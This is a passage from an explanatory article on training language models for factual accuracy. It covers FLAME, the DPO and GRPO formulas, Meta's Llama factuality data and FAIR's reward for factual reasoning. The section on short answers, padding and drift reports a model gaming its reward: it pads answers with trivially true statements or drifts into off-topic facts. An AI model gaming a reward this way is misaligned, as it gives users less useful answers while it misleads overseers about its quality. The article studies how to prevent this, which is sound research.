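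The retrieval-based biographies were much more accurate, but the models trained on them were less accurate. Fine-tuning on either kind of biography lowered the score, so the fair comparison for fine-tuning is between 35.7 and 37.9. That gap of 2.2 points on 183 people could be chance, and Lin and colleagues give no margins of error. The drop to 23.5 is far too large to be chance. This model wrote nearly three unsupported claims for every supported one.

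The only training that beat the pretrained model used pairs of biographies that the model itself had written. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford introduced this method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had models write several answers to the same prompt, ranked the answers by FActScore and trained on the ranked pairs with DPO. On biographies of 59 people who were not in the training data, their version of Llama 2 7B went from 12.2 to 17.1 supported claims and from 5.2 to 2.0 unsupported claims, which raised precision from 70% to 90%.

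The same recipe gained only about 4 points over the fine-tuned model in the FLAME pilot. The choice of people probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, while Min and colleagues' set includes very obscure ones. Training a model on rankings of its own answers can make it more likely to state facts it has already learned, but can't add facts about people who barely appear in its training data.

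Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group that agreed. Precision on biographies reached 85%, but the number of supported claims fell slightly, to 11.3. Like CoVe, this method uses the model's own consistency in place of evidence, but it does so to choose training data.

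The Stanford group also had people check answers from a tuned Llama 1 model. They rated its biographies 85% correct, up from 58% before tuning, which was about as large as the gain measured automatically. However, GPT-4 rated the tuned answers less conversational than the originals on 77.5% of 40 questions.

### Why unfamiliar facts encourage invention

Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-based biographies did harm because they contained facts the model had never learned. Suppose a biography says that Ines Halvorsen, a geologist invented for this example, mapped a glacier in 1911. A model that has never read about her has no basis for choosing 1911 over any other year, but training pushes it to write 1911 anyway. The model can memorize the date, which helps with nobody else, or become more likely to give a definite year after any unfamiliar name. The second change fits many training examples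 at once, so when a user later asks about another obscure geologist, the model makes up a year.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers that its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. If those answers were confident and detailed, the new one will be too. By the same logic, training can teach models to be cautious, and Lin and colleagues point to Kang and colleagues (2024), who proposed teaching them to decline or give less detail when a question is unfamiliar.

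Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured more directly how learning new facts affects hallucination. They fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied how many of the examples contained facts the model did not know. The models learned these facts much more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge, and as they eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

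*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a later experiment that included a control. Accuracy on questions outside the fine-tuning data reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was still learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. In the control, the model trained only on facts it already knew and accuracy stayed stable, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

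That drop looks more like forgetting than a habit of guessing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports similar damage from fine-tuning on new individuals, which quickly degraded what the model had learned about others in pretraining, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old facts back into the training data only partly prevented this.

The claim counts in the FLAME pilot fit the guessing explanation better. The models fine-tuned on the two kinds of biography made almost the same number of supported claims per biography, 13.4 and 13.5, but the one trained on retrieval-based text made about two more unsupported claims. Lin and colleagues did not measure which facts the model knew beforehand, so they can't confirm that unfamiliar facts caused the difference.

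### The DPO formula and a worked pair

The experiments on new facts used fine-tuning on example answers, while the much larger damage in the pilot came from DPO. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, and its formula helps explain the damage.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer *y*, and *p*₀(*y*) for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is *β* ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)), where *β* sets how much drift costs. The model that strikes the best balance satisfies

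*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)) + *c*

where *c* is the same for every answer to a given prompt. DPO also assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. If *y*₊ is the better answer and *y*₋ the worse, that chance is σ(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Putting the first formula into the second removes *c* and leaves a quantity that training can minimize without ever computing a reward:

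*L* = −ln σ( *β* ln(*p*(*y*₊) / *p*₀(*y*₊)) − *β* ln(*p*(*y*₋) / *p*₀(*y*₋)) )

Training averages this loss over all the pairs. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Lin and colleagues used *β* = 0.1. With that value, if training makes the better answer 150 times as probable and the worse one 1/150 as probable, the expression inside σ is about 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Across an answer of 200 words, a factor of 150 makes each word only about 2.5% more likely.

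The following pair of made-up biographies shows how this works for facts. The errors come from an example that Tian and colleagues published.

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist who was born in Paris in 1955 and began playing at the age of ten. | Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951 and studied at Harvard. |
| Supported claims | Cellist, Paris, 1955 | Paris, Harvard |
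| Unsupported claims | Age ten (he began at four) | Flutist, 1951 |
| Factual precision | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Training on this pair makes "cellist" and "1955" more likely and "flutist" and "1951" less likely, as intended. But the loss depends only on the probability of each whole answer, so training also makes the false claim about the age of ten more likely and the true claim about Harvard less likely. Over thousands of pairs, such mistakes should partly average out, because true claims appear more often in the better answers. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses the problem by labeling each sentence as correct or incorrect, then training only on the correct content of the better answer and the incorrect content of the worse one.

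The formula may also explain why the retrieval-based pairs did so much damage. DPO trains the model towards anything that distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones. When both answers come from the model's memory, one of the main differences is how many of their claims are right. If the better answers were all written with access to Wikipedia and the worse ones without it, they also differ in their specific details and phrasing, which a model can imitate without knowing the facts.

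Length alone doesn't explain the result. For the test subjects, the pretrained model made about 34 claims per biography with passages and 36 without, while the model trained on these pairs made almost 48. The trained model seems to have learned to produce more statements, and more specific ones, most of them false.

### How FLAME trains a model

Real users ask for much more than biographies, including bedtime stories, which don't need to be true. Lin and colleagues therefore applied the lesson from the pilot only where facts matter. They used Llama 2 70B, which is ten times the size of the pilot model.

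The FLAME paper compares its method with a standard recipe. In that recipe, the pretrained model first learns from 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, taken from the public Open Assistant collection, and from 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer from 1 to 5. It then writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and grades them for helpfulness, such as whether the answer is relevant, complete and clear. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer with the highest grade to the one with the lowest.

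FLAME changes this recipe in the following steps:

1. **Sort the instructions.** A model trained with the standard first stage reads each instruction and says whether answering it requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Of the 3,200 instructions, 1,013 counted as factual.
2. **Fine-tune on two sources.** For factual instructions, the pretrained model writes ten answers of its own, after seeing human answers to the five most similar instructions. These replace the human answer in training. For all other instructions, the human answer stays.
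3. **Build factual pairs.** The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of the further instructions. For the factual ones, an automatic check scores each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
4. **Train on both kinds of pair.** DPO uses about 4,200 factual pairs together with about 18,600 helpfulness pairs, which the model makes by grading its own answers as before.

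The researchers also discard a factual pair if the two answers' helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5. Suppose the Yo-Yo Ma answers came from this process, and the model scored the more factual one 3.67 for helpfulness and the less factual one 4.00. The researchers would keep the pair. If the less factual answer scored 4.67 because it was longer and better organized, they would discard the pair, since training on it would teach the model to be less helpful.

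The automatic check that chooses the pairs is weak. The researchers ranked model answers by the number of errors the check found and compared this with a ranking based on human annotations. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.34, so the check would put two random answers in the same order as the humans about two times in three. FLAME pairs the highest- and lowest-ranked of four answers, which should be easier to order, but many of its pairs are probably still in the wrong order.

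Judging whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the agreement to 0.25, which supports splitting the text first.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with the one from the standard recipe, so a win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 found the two equally good overall.

| Llama 2 70B | Win rate | Biography FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
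|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning, no DPO | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning, helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning, factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning, both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
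| Llama 2 Chat, as Meta released it | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than the standard recipe on biographies. It made 6.5 fewer unsupported claims per biography and 1.3 more supported ones, so the gain did not come from leaving out supported claims. Its win rate was 51.2% over 805 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. This shows that FLAME lost little or no helpfulness in this test, but not that it became more helpful. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, they got a higher FActScore of 54.2 but a win rate of only 37.7%.

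Training on factual pairs alone also raised the FActScore, but it lowered the win rate to 40.8%. Tian and colleagues trained in a similar way, but their tests on biographies and medical questions could not show that a model trained only for accuracy becomes worse at following other instructions. Shorter answers may explain part of the drop. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on factual pairs alone gave answers about a fifth shorter than those from the standard recipe, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in this kind of training tend to prefer longer answers.

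The pretrained model with examples in its prompt had the highest FActScore in the table, with none of this training. The standard recipe scored 10.8 points lower, and FLAME made up about half of that difference.

But the pretrained model also wrote about half as much. FLAME's biographies had about 26 more claims, of which roughly 41% were supported, while the standard recipe's had about 31 more, of which only 30% were supported. Part of the loss in precision therefore comes from writing longer biographies, in which the later facts tend to be less reliable. With a target of 26 supported claims, VeriScore's setting for biographies, the F1 score is about 0.56 for the pretrained model, 0.58 for the standard recipe and 0.65 for FLAME. These figures are rough because the two measures split text differently, but they put FLAME ahead of the pretrained model, which has the best precision.

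Most of the improvement on biographies came from the change to fine-tuning. The next table shows results for the two parts of the method separately and adds two of the EWE test sets, AlpacaFact (241 prompts) and Fava (141 prompts).

| FActScore | Biographies | AlpacaFact | Fava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| With the model's own answers in fine-tuning | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
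| With factual pairs in DPO | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| With both (FLAME) | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

On AlpacaFact and Fava, the factual pairs contributed more than the fine-tuning change. Using both changes together beat using either one alone on every set, which is reasonable evidence that both help. But FActScore is less trustworthy on AlpacaFact and Fava because Min and colleagues built it for biographies.

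These scores are also partly circular, like EWE's, because both the check used to build the factual pairs and the FActScore judge that graded the results relied on Wikipedia and a small Llama model. The Stanford group had people rate the factual accuracy of its own model's answers across a whole test set, but Lin and colleagues did not do this for FLAME.

Readers also cannot compare these scores with those from other papers. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 33.2 here, but Dhuliawala and colleagues gave it 41.3 using the same kind of judge and probably the same 183 people. That eight-point gap is larger than FLAME's whole gain, so CoVe's 71.4 and FLAME's 47.9 don't show which method works better.

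Lin and colleagues also print some of the answers. For Marianne McAndrew, an actress with very little online coverage, the standard model produced a list of ten points with many wrong facts. FLAME's model wrote a shorter biography, but it still dated the film of *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early. For Ji Sung, a famous South Korean actor, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. The researchers conclude that FLAME's model gives detailed answers to most requests but less detail on subjects it is probably unfamiliar with.

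### Does sorting the instructions matter?

Lin and colleagues also trained versions without the sorting step. They then had no way to choose between human answers and the model's own, so they fine-tuned on both for every instruction. The FActScore on biographies fell from 49.5 to 48.4, and the win rate against the standard fine-tuned model fell from 51.2% to 47.6%.

For DPO, they built factual pairs from all instructions, including requests for stories and opinions. This time the FActScore was higher without sorting the instructions, 46.8 against 45.0, but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. Checking every answer for facts made the model more factual but less useful, for much the same reason that training on factual pairs alone did.

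These FActScore differences are all under two points, on 183 biographies. The win rates fell by 3.6 and 4.9 points, which is near the margin of error for a single comparison, though both changes were in the same direction. The results are therefore fair evidence that sorting protects helpfulness, but little evidence that it improves accuracy.

The researchers also tried sorting more finely, by sentence. Many sentences in a factual answer, such as "Of course," contain nothing to check, so the researchers had the model pick out the sentences that needed checking and computed the factual score from those alone. The FActScore fell to 42.9, barely above the standard recipe. They suspect that the model sorted the sentences unreliably. In one of their examples, it marked steps in the solution of a cubic equation as claims that needed checking against Wikipedia.

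Other ways of building the factual pairs made almost no difference. The team tried using every pair of answers with clearly different factual scores, and ranking answers by a weighted sum of factual accuracy and helpfulness. Both methods relied on the same weak check and produced many more pairs, 5,126 and 6,340 instead of 3,315, but the FActScore stayed within 0.2 points and the win rate fell slightly.

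### Factuality training in Meta's released models

FLAME was a research experiment, and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already released, did not use it. Two months after the FLAME paper, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report on its next generation of models. The report includes a short section on factuality that starts from the same idea: training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" and should not try to add knowledge. For this it cites Gekhman and colleagues. The procedure has six steps:

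1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Suppose the question is what year Ines Halvorsen mapped the Storfonn glacier, and the passage gives the year as 1911. If Llama 3 answers 1908, 1923, 1915 and 1930, all four answers are informative but wrong, so the training data pairs the question with a refusal. If it answers 1911 each time, it has learned the fact and there is no reason to refuse. An answer such as "I'm not certain" is uninformative, so it doesn't lead to a refusal in the training data, presumably because the model is already doing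 what Meta wants.

When all four of a model's answers to a short question are wrong, they all have a factual precision of zero, and FLAME has no better answer to prefer. The Llama 3 procedure fills this gap by supplying a refusal. In a long biography, however, the model may know half of the facts. A refusal would leave those out too, while FLAME's ranking can teach the model to keep them.

FLAME checks answers against Wikipedia, while the Llama 3 procedure checks them against text from the model's own pretraining data. A wrong answer therefore means the model did not retain a fact it had the chance to learn. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that pretraining data is not always correct, so Meta added a small amount of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

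The factuality section gives no figures for how much this training reduced hallucinations or how often the model refused questions it could have answered, so readers cannot tell whether it worked. It also does not discuss questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which are the hardest cases for a rule based on consistent failure.

Meta has said less about later models. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of Llama 4, describes a new order of training: light fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta found that too much fine-tuning and DPO restricted what the model could explore during reinforcement learning and hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. It used DPO at the end only to fix particular problems with answer quality. The announcement does not mention factuality training or hallucination.

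Meta trained Llama 3 with fine-tuning and DPO, the two stages that FLAME modifies. Both play a smaller part in Llama 4, so factuality training for a similar model would fit more naturally into the reinforcement learning stage. Chen and colleagues at FAIR used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models for factuality, with DPO as a baseline.

In April 2026, Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on the successor to Llama 4. Its summary and scorecards give the finished model's hallucination score on a set of short factual questions, but describe no method for making the model more factual. Meta may well train its current models for factuality without publishing how, since companies often keep such details private. But nothing in these accounts of Llama 4 and Muse Spark shows that FLAME or the Llama 3 procedure is still in use.

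## Reinforcement learning for factual reasoning

FLAME builds its preference pairs once, so DPO keeps training on old answers while the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step and learns from their scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which FAIR released in August 2025 and revised in July 2026, Chen and colleagues used this method to train a small model to reason before it writes a long factual answer. They began by measuring how factual existing reasoning models were, which developers had trained in the same way for mathematics and code.

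### The factual errors of reasoning models

They compared two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same developers on six sets of prompts. Four sets come from the EWE tests: LongFact, Fava, AlpacaFact and the biographies. The fifth, FactBench-Hard, contains 532 questions that people had put to chatbots, chosen because models often answer them with false claims. The sixth is the hardest part of FACTORY, a set that FAIR built. The table gives VeriScore averages over the six sets, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer to its counterpart's.

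| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise than their counterparts on every set. QwQ-32B made more supported claims, so its answers were more detailed but less precise, while DeepSeek-R1 made fewer. GPT-4o still chose the reasoning models' answers more often overall. But factual errors had little effect on its judgments in the EWE tests, so these win rates reflect helpfulness more than accuracy.

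Chen and colleagues suspect the gap arose because developers trained these models mainly on mathematics and code and overlooked factuality. They did not test this, and the models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same model, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 on questions with short answers. For most of the models, reasoning raised accuracy and reduced hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated more with reasoning on, partly because with reasoning off it declined more than 58% of the questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

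Reasoning helps even with facts that need no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that it lets models recall facts they have stored but would otherwise almost never produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, in models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but could not state directly, and less than 20% of the facts it had not stored.

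Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that reasoning in Qwen3 models corrected some answers to trivia questions but made others wrong that had been right. In *HalluWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions about small artificial worlds. With reasoning on, Sonnet made fewer mistakes about what it had been shown (1.1% instead of 2.8%) but more about causes and consequences (24.0% instead of 19.7%). Opus's error rates moved in the same directions.

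Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted every answer that did not abstain as a hallucination. Reasoning models generally did worse. When asked what an invented term means, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a meaning 67% of the time, compared with 9% for the ordinary Qwen 3 8B. But Gemma 3 12B, which they class with the ordinary models, did so 87% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, invented meanings less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort (41% versus 55%), so longer reasoning can't fully explain why reasoning models did worse.

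*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lends some support to the explanation from Chen and colleagues. It tested four reasoning models on factual questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, which such models do not need for mathematics. The models reasoned better about recall with the instruction, and reinforcement learning on factual questions can also improve this reasoning.

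These later studies all use short questions, invented terms or artificial worlds. None scores long answers claim by claim, so it is unclear whether the 10 to 13 point gap from 2025 persists in newer models.

### The reward

A program cannot check a long factual answer against a stored one, as it can in mathematics, so Chen and colleagues combined VeriScore's counts with the verdict of a judge model. If an answer makes *T* claims and the search results support *F* of them, the reward is

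*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* *J*

The first term is close to factual precision. The second grows logarithmically with the detail level, so each additional claim adds less than the one before. *J* is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* determine how much the detail level and the judge's verdict contribute to the reward. An answer that fails to separate the reasoning from the final text in the required format gets a reward of −1.

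The table gives the reward for four answers that do not win the judge's vote, using natural logarithms.

| Supported claims | Plain precision | Reward, *λ* = 0 | Reward, *λ* = 0.01 | Reward, *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

Plain precision gives the same score to an answer with one claim and an answer with 50, if all the claims are correct. The extra 1 in the denominator halves the score of the one-claim answer and barely changes the scores of longer ones. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also gives the longer of two equally precise answers a higher score, even when *λ* is 0.

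This protection weakens quickly as answers get longer. An answer with five claims, all correct, scores 0.83, while one with 30 correct claims out of 40 scores 0.73, although a reader may get much more from the second. The second answer scores higher only when the detail term has the larger weight of 0.1.

The formula also implies that, with *λ* at 0, adding a claim with probability *q* of being supported raises the expected reward only if *q* is greater than *F* / (*T* + 1). A model that has written 30 supported claims out of 40 gains by adding a claim if it is more than 73% likely to be supported. With *λ* at 0.1, the threshold falls to about 65%. To apply these thresholds, a model needs some sense of which of its claims are shaky, so the reward encourages a kind of caution. But a safe claim raises the reward just as much if it has nothing to do with the question.

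### Short answers, padding and drift

This gap between the reward and its purpose can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues describe three forms.

**Short answers.** A reward for precision alone favours brevity, and the detail term is meant to counter this.

A model can pad its answer with general statements that are almost certainly true. If it adds ten of them to an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the first term of the reward rises from 0.73 to 0.78, but the reader learns nothing useful from the additions.

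In an early experiment, the researchers asked their model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then drifted into a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail.

The judge is meant to prevent padding and drift. It is Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which training starts. In response to a single prompt, it writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the new one is better. The prompt says that the judge need not check facts and should ignore length. Chen and colleagues chose this arrangement because it directly shows whether training has made answers less helpful and avoids running a separate model to produce the reference answers.

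The judge's vote is worth 0.1 in the main experiments, roughly the value of four supported claims in a 40-claim answer. That is enough to discourage mild padding. If the answer with 30 of 40 claims supported loses the vote because of padding, the model would need about 25 extra true statements to make up the difference. The vote is less effective against drift. An honest answer about Wildes that has 8 of 12 claims supported and wins the vote scores 0.72, while an answer with 40 correct claims, nearly all about immigration law, scores 0.98 without the vote. The incentive to drift is therefore strongest when the model knows little about the subject.

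The judge has other weaknesses. It is a small model, it can identify which of the two answers is its own, and its verdict does not distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Chen and colleagues found it worked reasonably well but did not try a stronger judge.

### Prompts, examples and a faster VeriScore

FLAME used a model to pick out factual questions from an existing collection. Chen and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a large set of real conversations with chatbots, but the model's choices were unreliable and included many poor questions. They had Llama 4 write new questions instead. Each request included four real WildChat prompts and two factual questions from LongFact, so that the new questions would sound like those of real users and still call for knowledge. The results include questions about how saltwater intrusion barriers protect coastal aquifers and how credit card interest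 is calculated.

They produced 7,000 questions this way, 3,000 for fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. Other papers have since reused the questions, including *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026). The LongFact examples came from outside the test questions but share their style, so LongFact is probably a slightly easier test for the trained model than the other five sets.

Fine-tuning teaches the model the format. The researchers wrote two examples by hand, in which the writer recalls facts about a subject, questions the doubtful ones and then composes an answer. In the example about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the writer recalls a starting time for the rally, doubts it and decides to leave it out. Llama 3.1 8B followed these examples to write ten answers to each of the 3,000 questions. The researchers rated the answers with VeriScore and used the most precise answer to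 each question as a training example.

The second hand-written example, about the Pech Merle cave in France, lacks this kind of caution in its answer. According to the reasoning, the cave might belong to a UNESCO World Heritage listing, and the answer should mention this if so. The answer then states that the cave does belong to one and names a listing for the Vézère valley, which is in a different department.

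Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer as soon as the model writes it, but the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, working through the text one sentence at a time. The new version sends all the sentences to a language model together, runs the Google searches in parallel, and has the model judge all the claims in parallel, which cuts the average time to under five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar speed-up for VeriScore, from 235 seconds to 11.

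Running the steps in parallel takes less time but the same amount of work. In that second set of timings, VeriScore ran about 33 searches and processed more than 330,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) either way. Chen and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for checking alone, plus 40 for training and writing the answers. The training run scored 16,000 answers, which would take more than 600,000 Google searches at about 40 claims per answer and one search per claim.

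### The GRPO formula and a worked group

The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, here four, and the reward function scores each one. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃ + *R*₄) / 4

The table shows an invented group, with *λ* at 0 and *μ* at 0.1.

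| Answer | Supported claims | Wins the judge's vote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 40 | Yes | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 30 of 40 | No | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 18 of 20 | No | 0.86 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 28 of 40 | Yes | 0.78 | +0.01 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Here, training most strongly reinforces the shortest answer, although the judge did not prefer it. Answer 1 has a negative advantage, although the judge preferred it to the reference.

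In the full formula, the loss adds up a term for every word *t* of every answer *i*:

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₜ min( *ρ* *A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*) *A*ᵢ )

Here *ρ* is the probability the model now gives the word, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps *ρ* within a narrow band around 1, so that no single update changes the model too much. As in DPO, training also penalizes drift from the starting model. Chen and colleagues update the model only once per group, so *ρ* is still 1 when they compute the update, and the clipping should have no effect.

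They use Dr. GRPO, a variant that, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group or average over the length of each answer.

Like DPO, GRPO does not distinguish between true and false claims within an answer, because it gives every word the same advantage.

### Results on six test sets

Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO model on the same 4,000 questions. For each question they sampled ten answers and paired the two that differed most in precision, requiring a gap of at least 10 points. The two answers also had to be nearly equal in length, because precise answers tend to be shorter and DPO would otherwise teach the model to write less. This left 3,700 pairs.

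The table gives the averages over the six sets. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter, probably because the most precise of ten answers is often short. DPO and GRPO then reached almost the same precision, but GRPO's answers were more detailed and helpful. GRPO cut the average number of unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.8 and added 5.5 supported ones, so the gain did not come simply from writing less.

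With 1,768 prompts in the six sets, chance alone could move an average win rate by about 2.6 points either way. The 54.4% is therefore probably a real improvement over the untrained model, at least as judged by GPT-4o, while the fine-tuned model's 51.0% is not distinguishable from a tie. This margin covers only the choice of prompts. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary between runs.

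On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8. More than half of the claims in the trained model's biographies still lacked support.

The paper prints two answers to the question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" The untrained model listed 1,600 beds and a riot in 1839 that killed 13 patients, named a founder of the psychiatric ward, and said the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out the riot, the founder and Quine, kept the hospital's long history of psychiatric care, and added the street address. It also wrote that the hospital offers "a broad spectrum of medical specialties" and can handle emergencies, which is true of most large hospitals.

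Averaged over the six sets, the trained model was also more precise than DeepSeek-V3 (68.1% versus 55.0%) and made nearly as many supported claims (29.0 versus 30.7). DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters and has certainly stored more facts, so the smaller model's higher precision must come from having learned which claims to make.

### What each part of the reward contributed

Chen and colleagues trained more versions of the model with parts of the reward switched off. The scores are again averages over the six sets.

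| Reward | *λ* | *μ* | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
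| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper presents a reward with three parts, but the model behind its headline results sets *λ* to 0, which removes the detail term. That model is trained on the precision and judge terms, with a slight preference for longer answers created by the extra 1 in the denominator.

In this table, the precision-only reward raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 and lowered the total number of claims only from about 46 to 40. Chen and colleagues, however, say that training on precision alone made their model write much shorter answers. The extra 1 in the denominator may have prevented a larger drop here, or the much shorter answers may have come from earlier experiments with a different set-up.

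The table contains better evidence of padding. Adding the detail term without the judge raised both precision and detail, giving the best VeriScore results, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers read these answers and found that the model had added general, correct statements with little bearing on the question.

Adding the judge restored the win rate but slightly lowered precision. With all three parts and a small weight on detail, the model made about 13% more supported claims than the main model and won 51.8% of comparisons, too close to 50% to count as better than the untrained model. A larger weight on detail raised the number of supported claims by 88% over the untrained model, but the win rate fell below 50% again. Chen and colleagues consider the main model a reasonable choice for users who want direct answers, and the version with a small weight on detail a reasonable choice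 for those who want more background.

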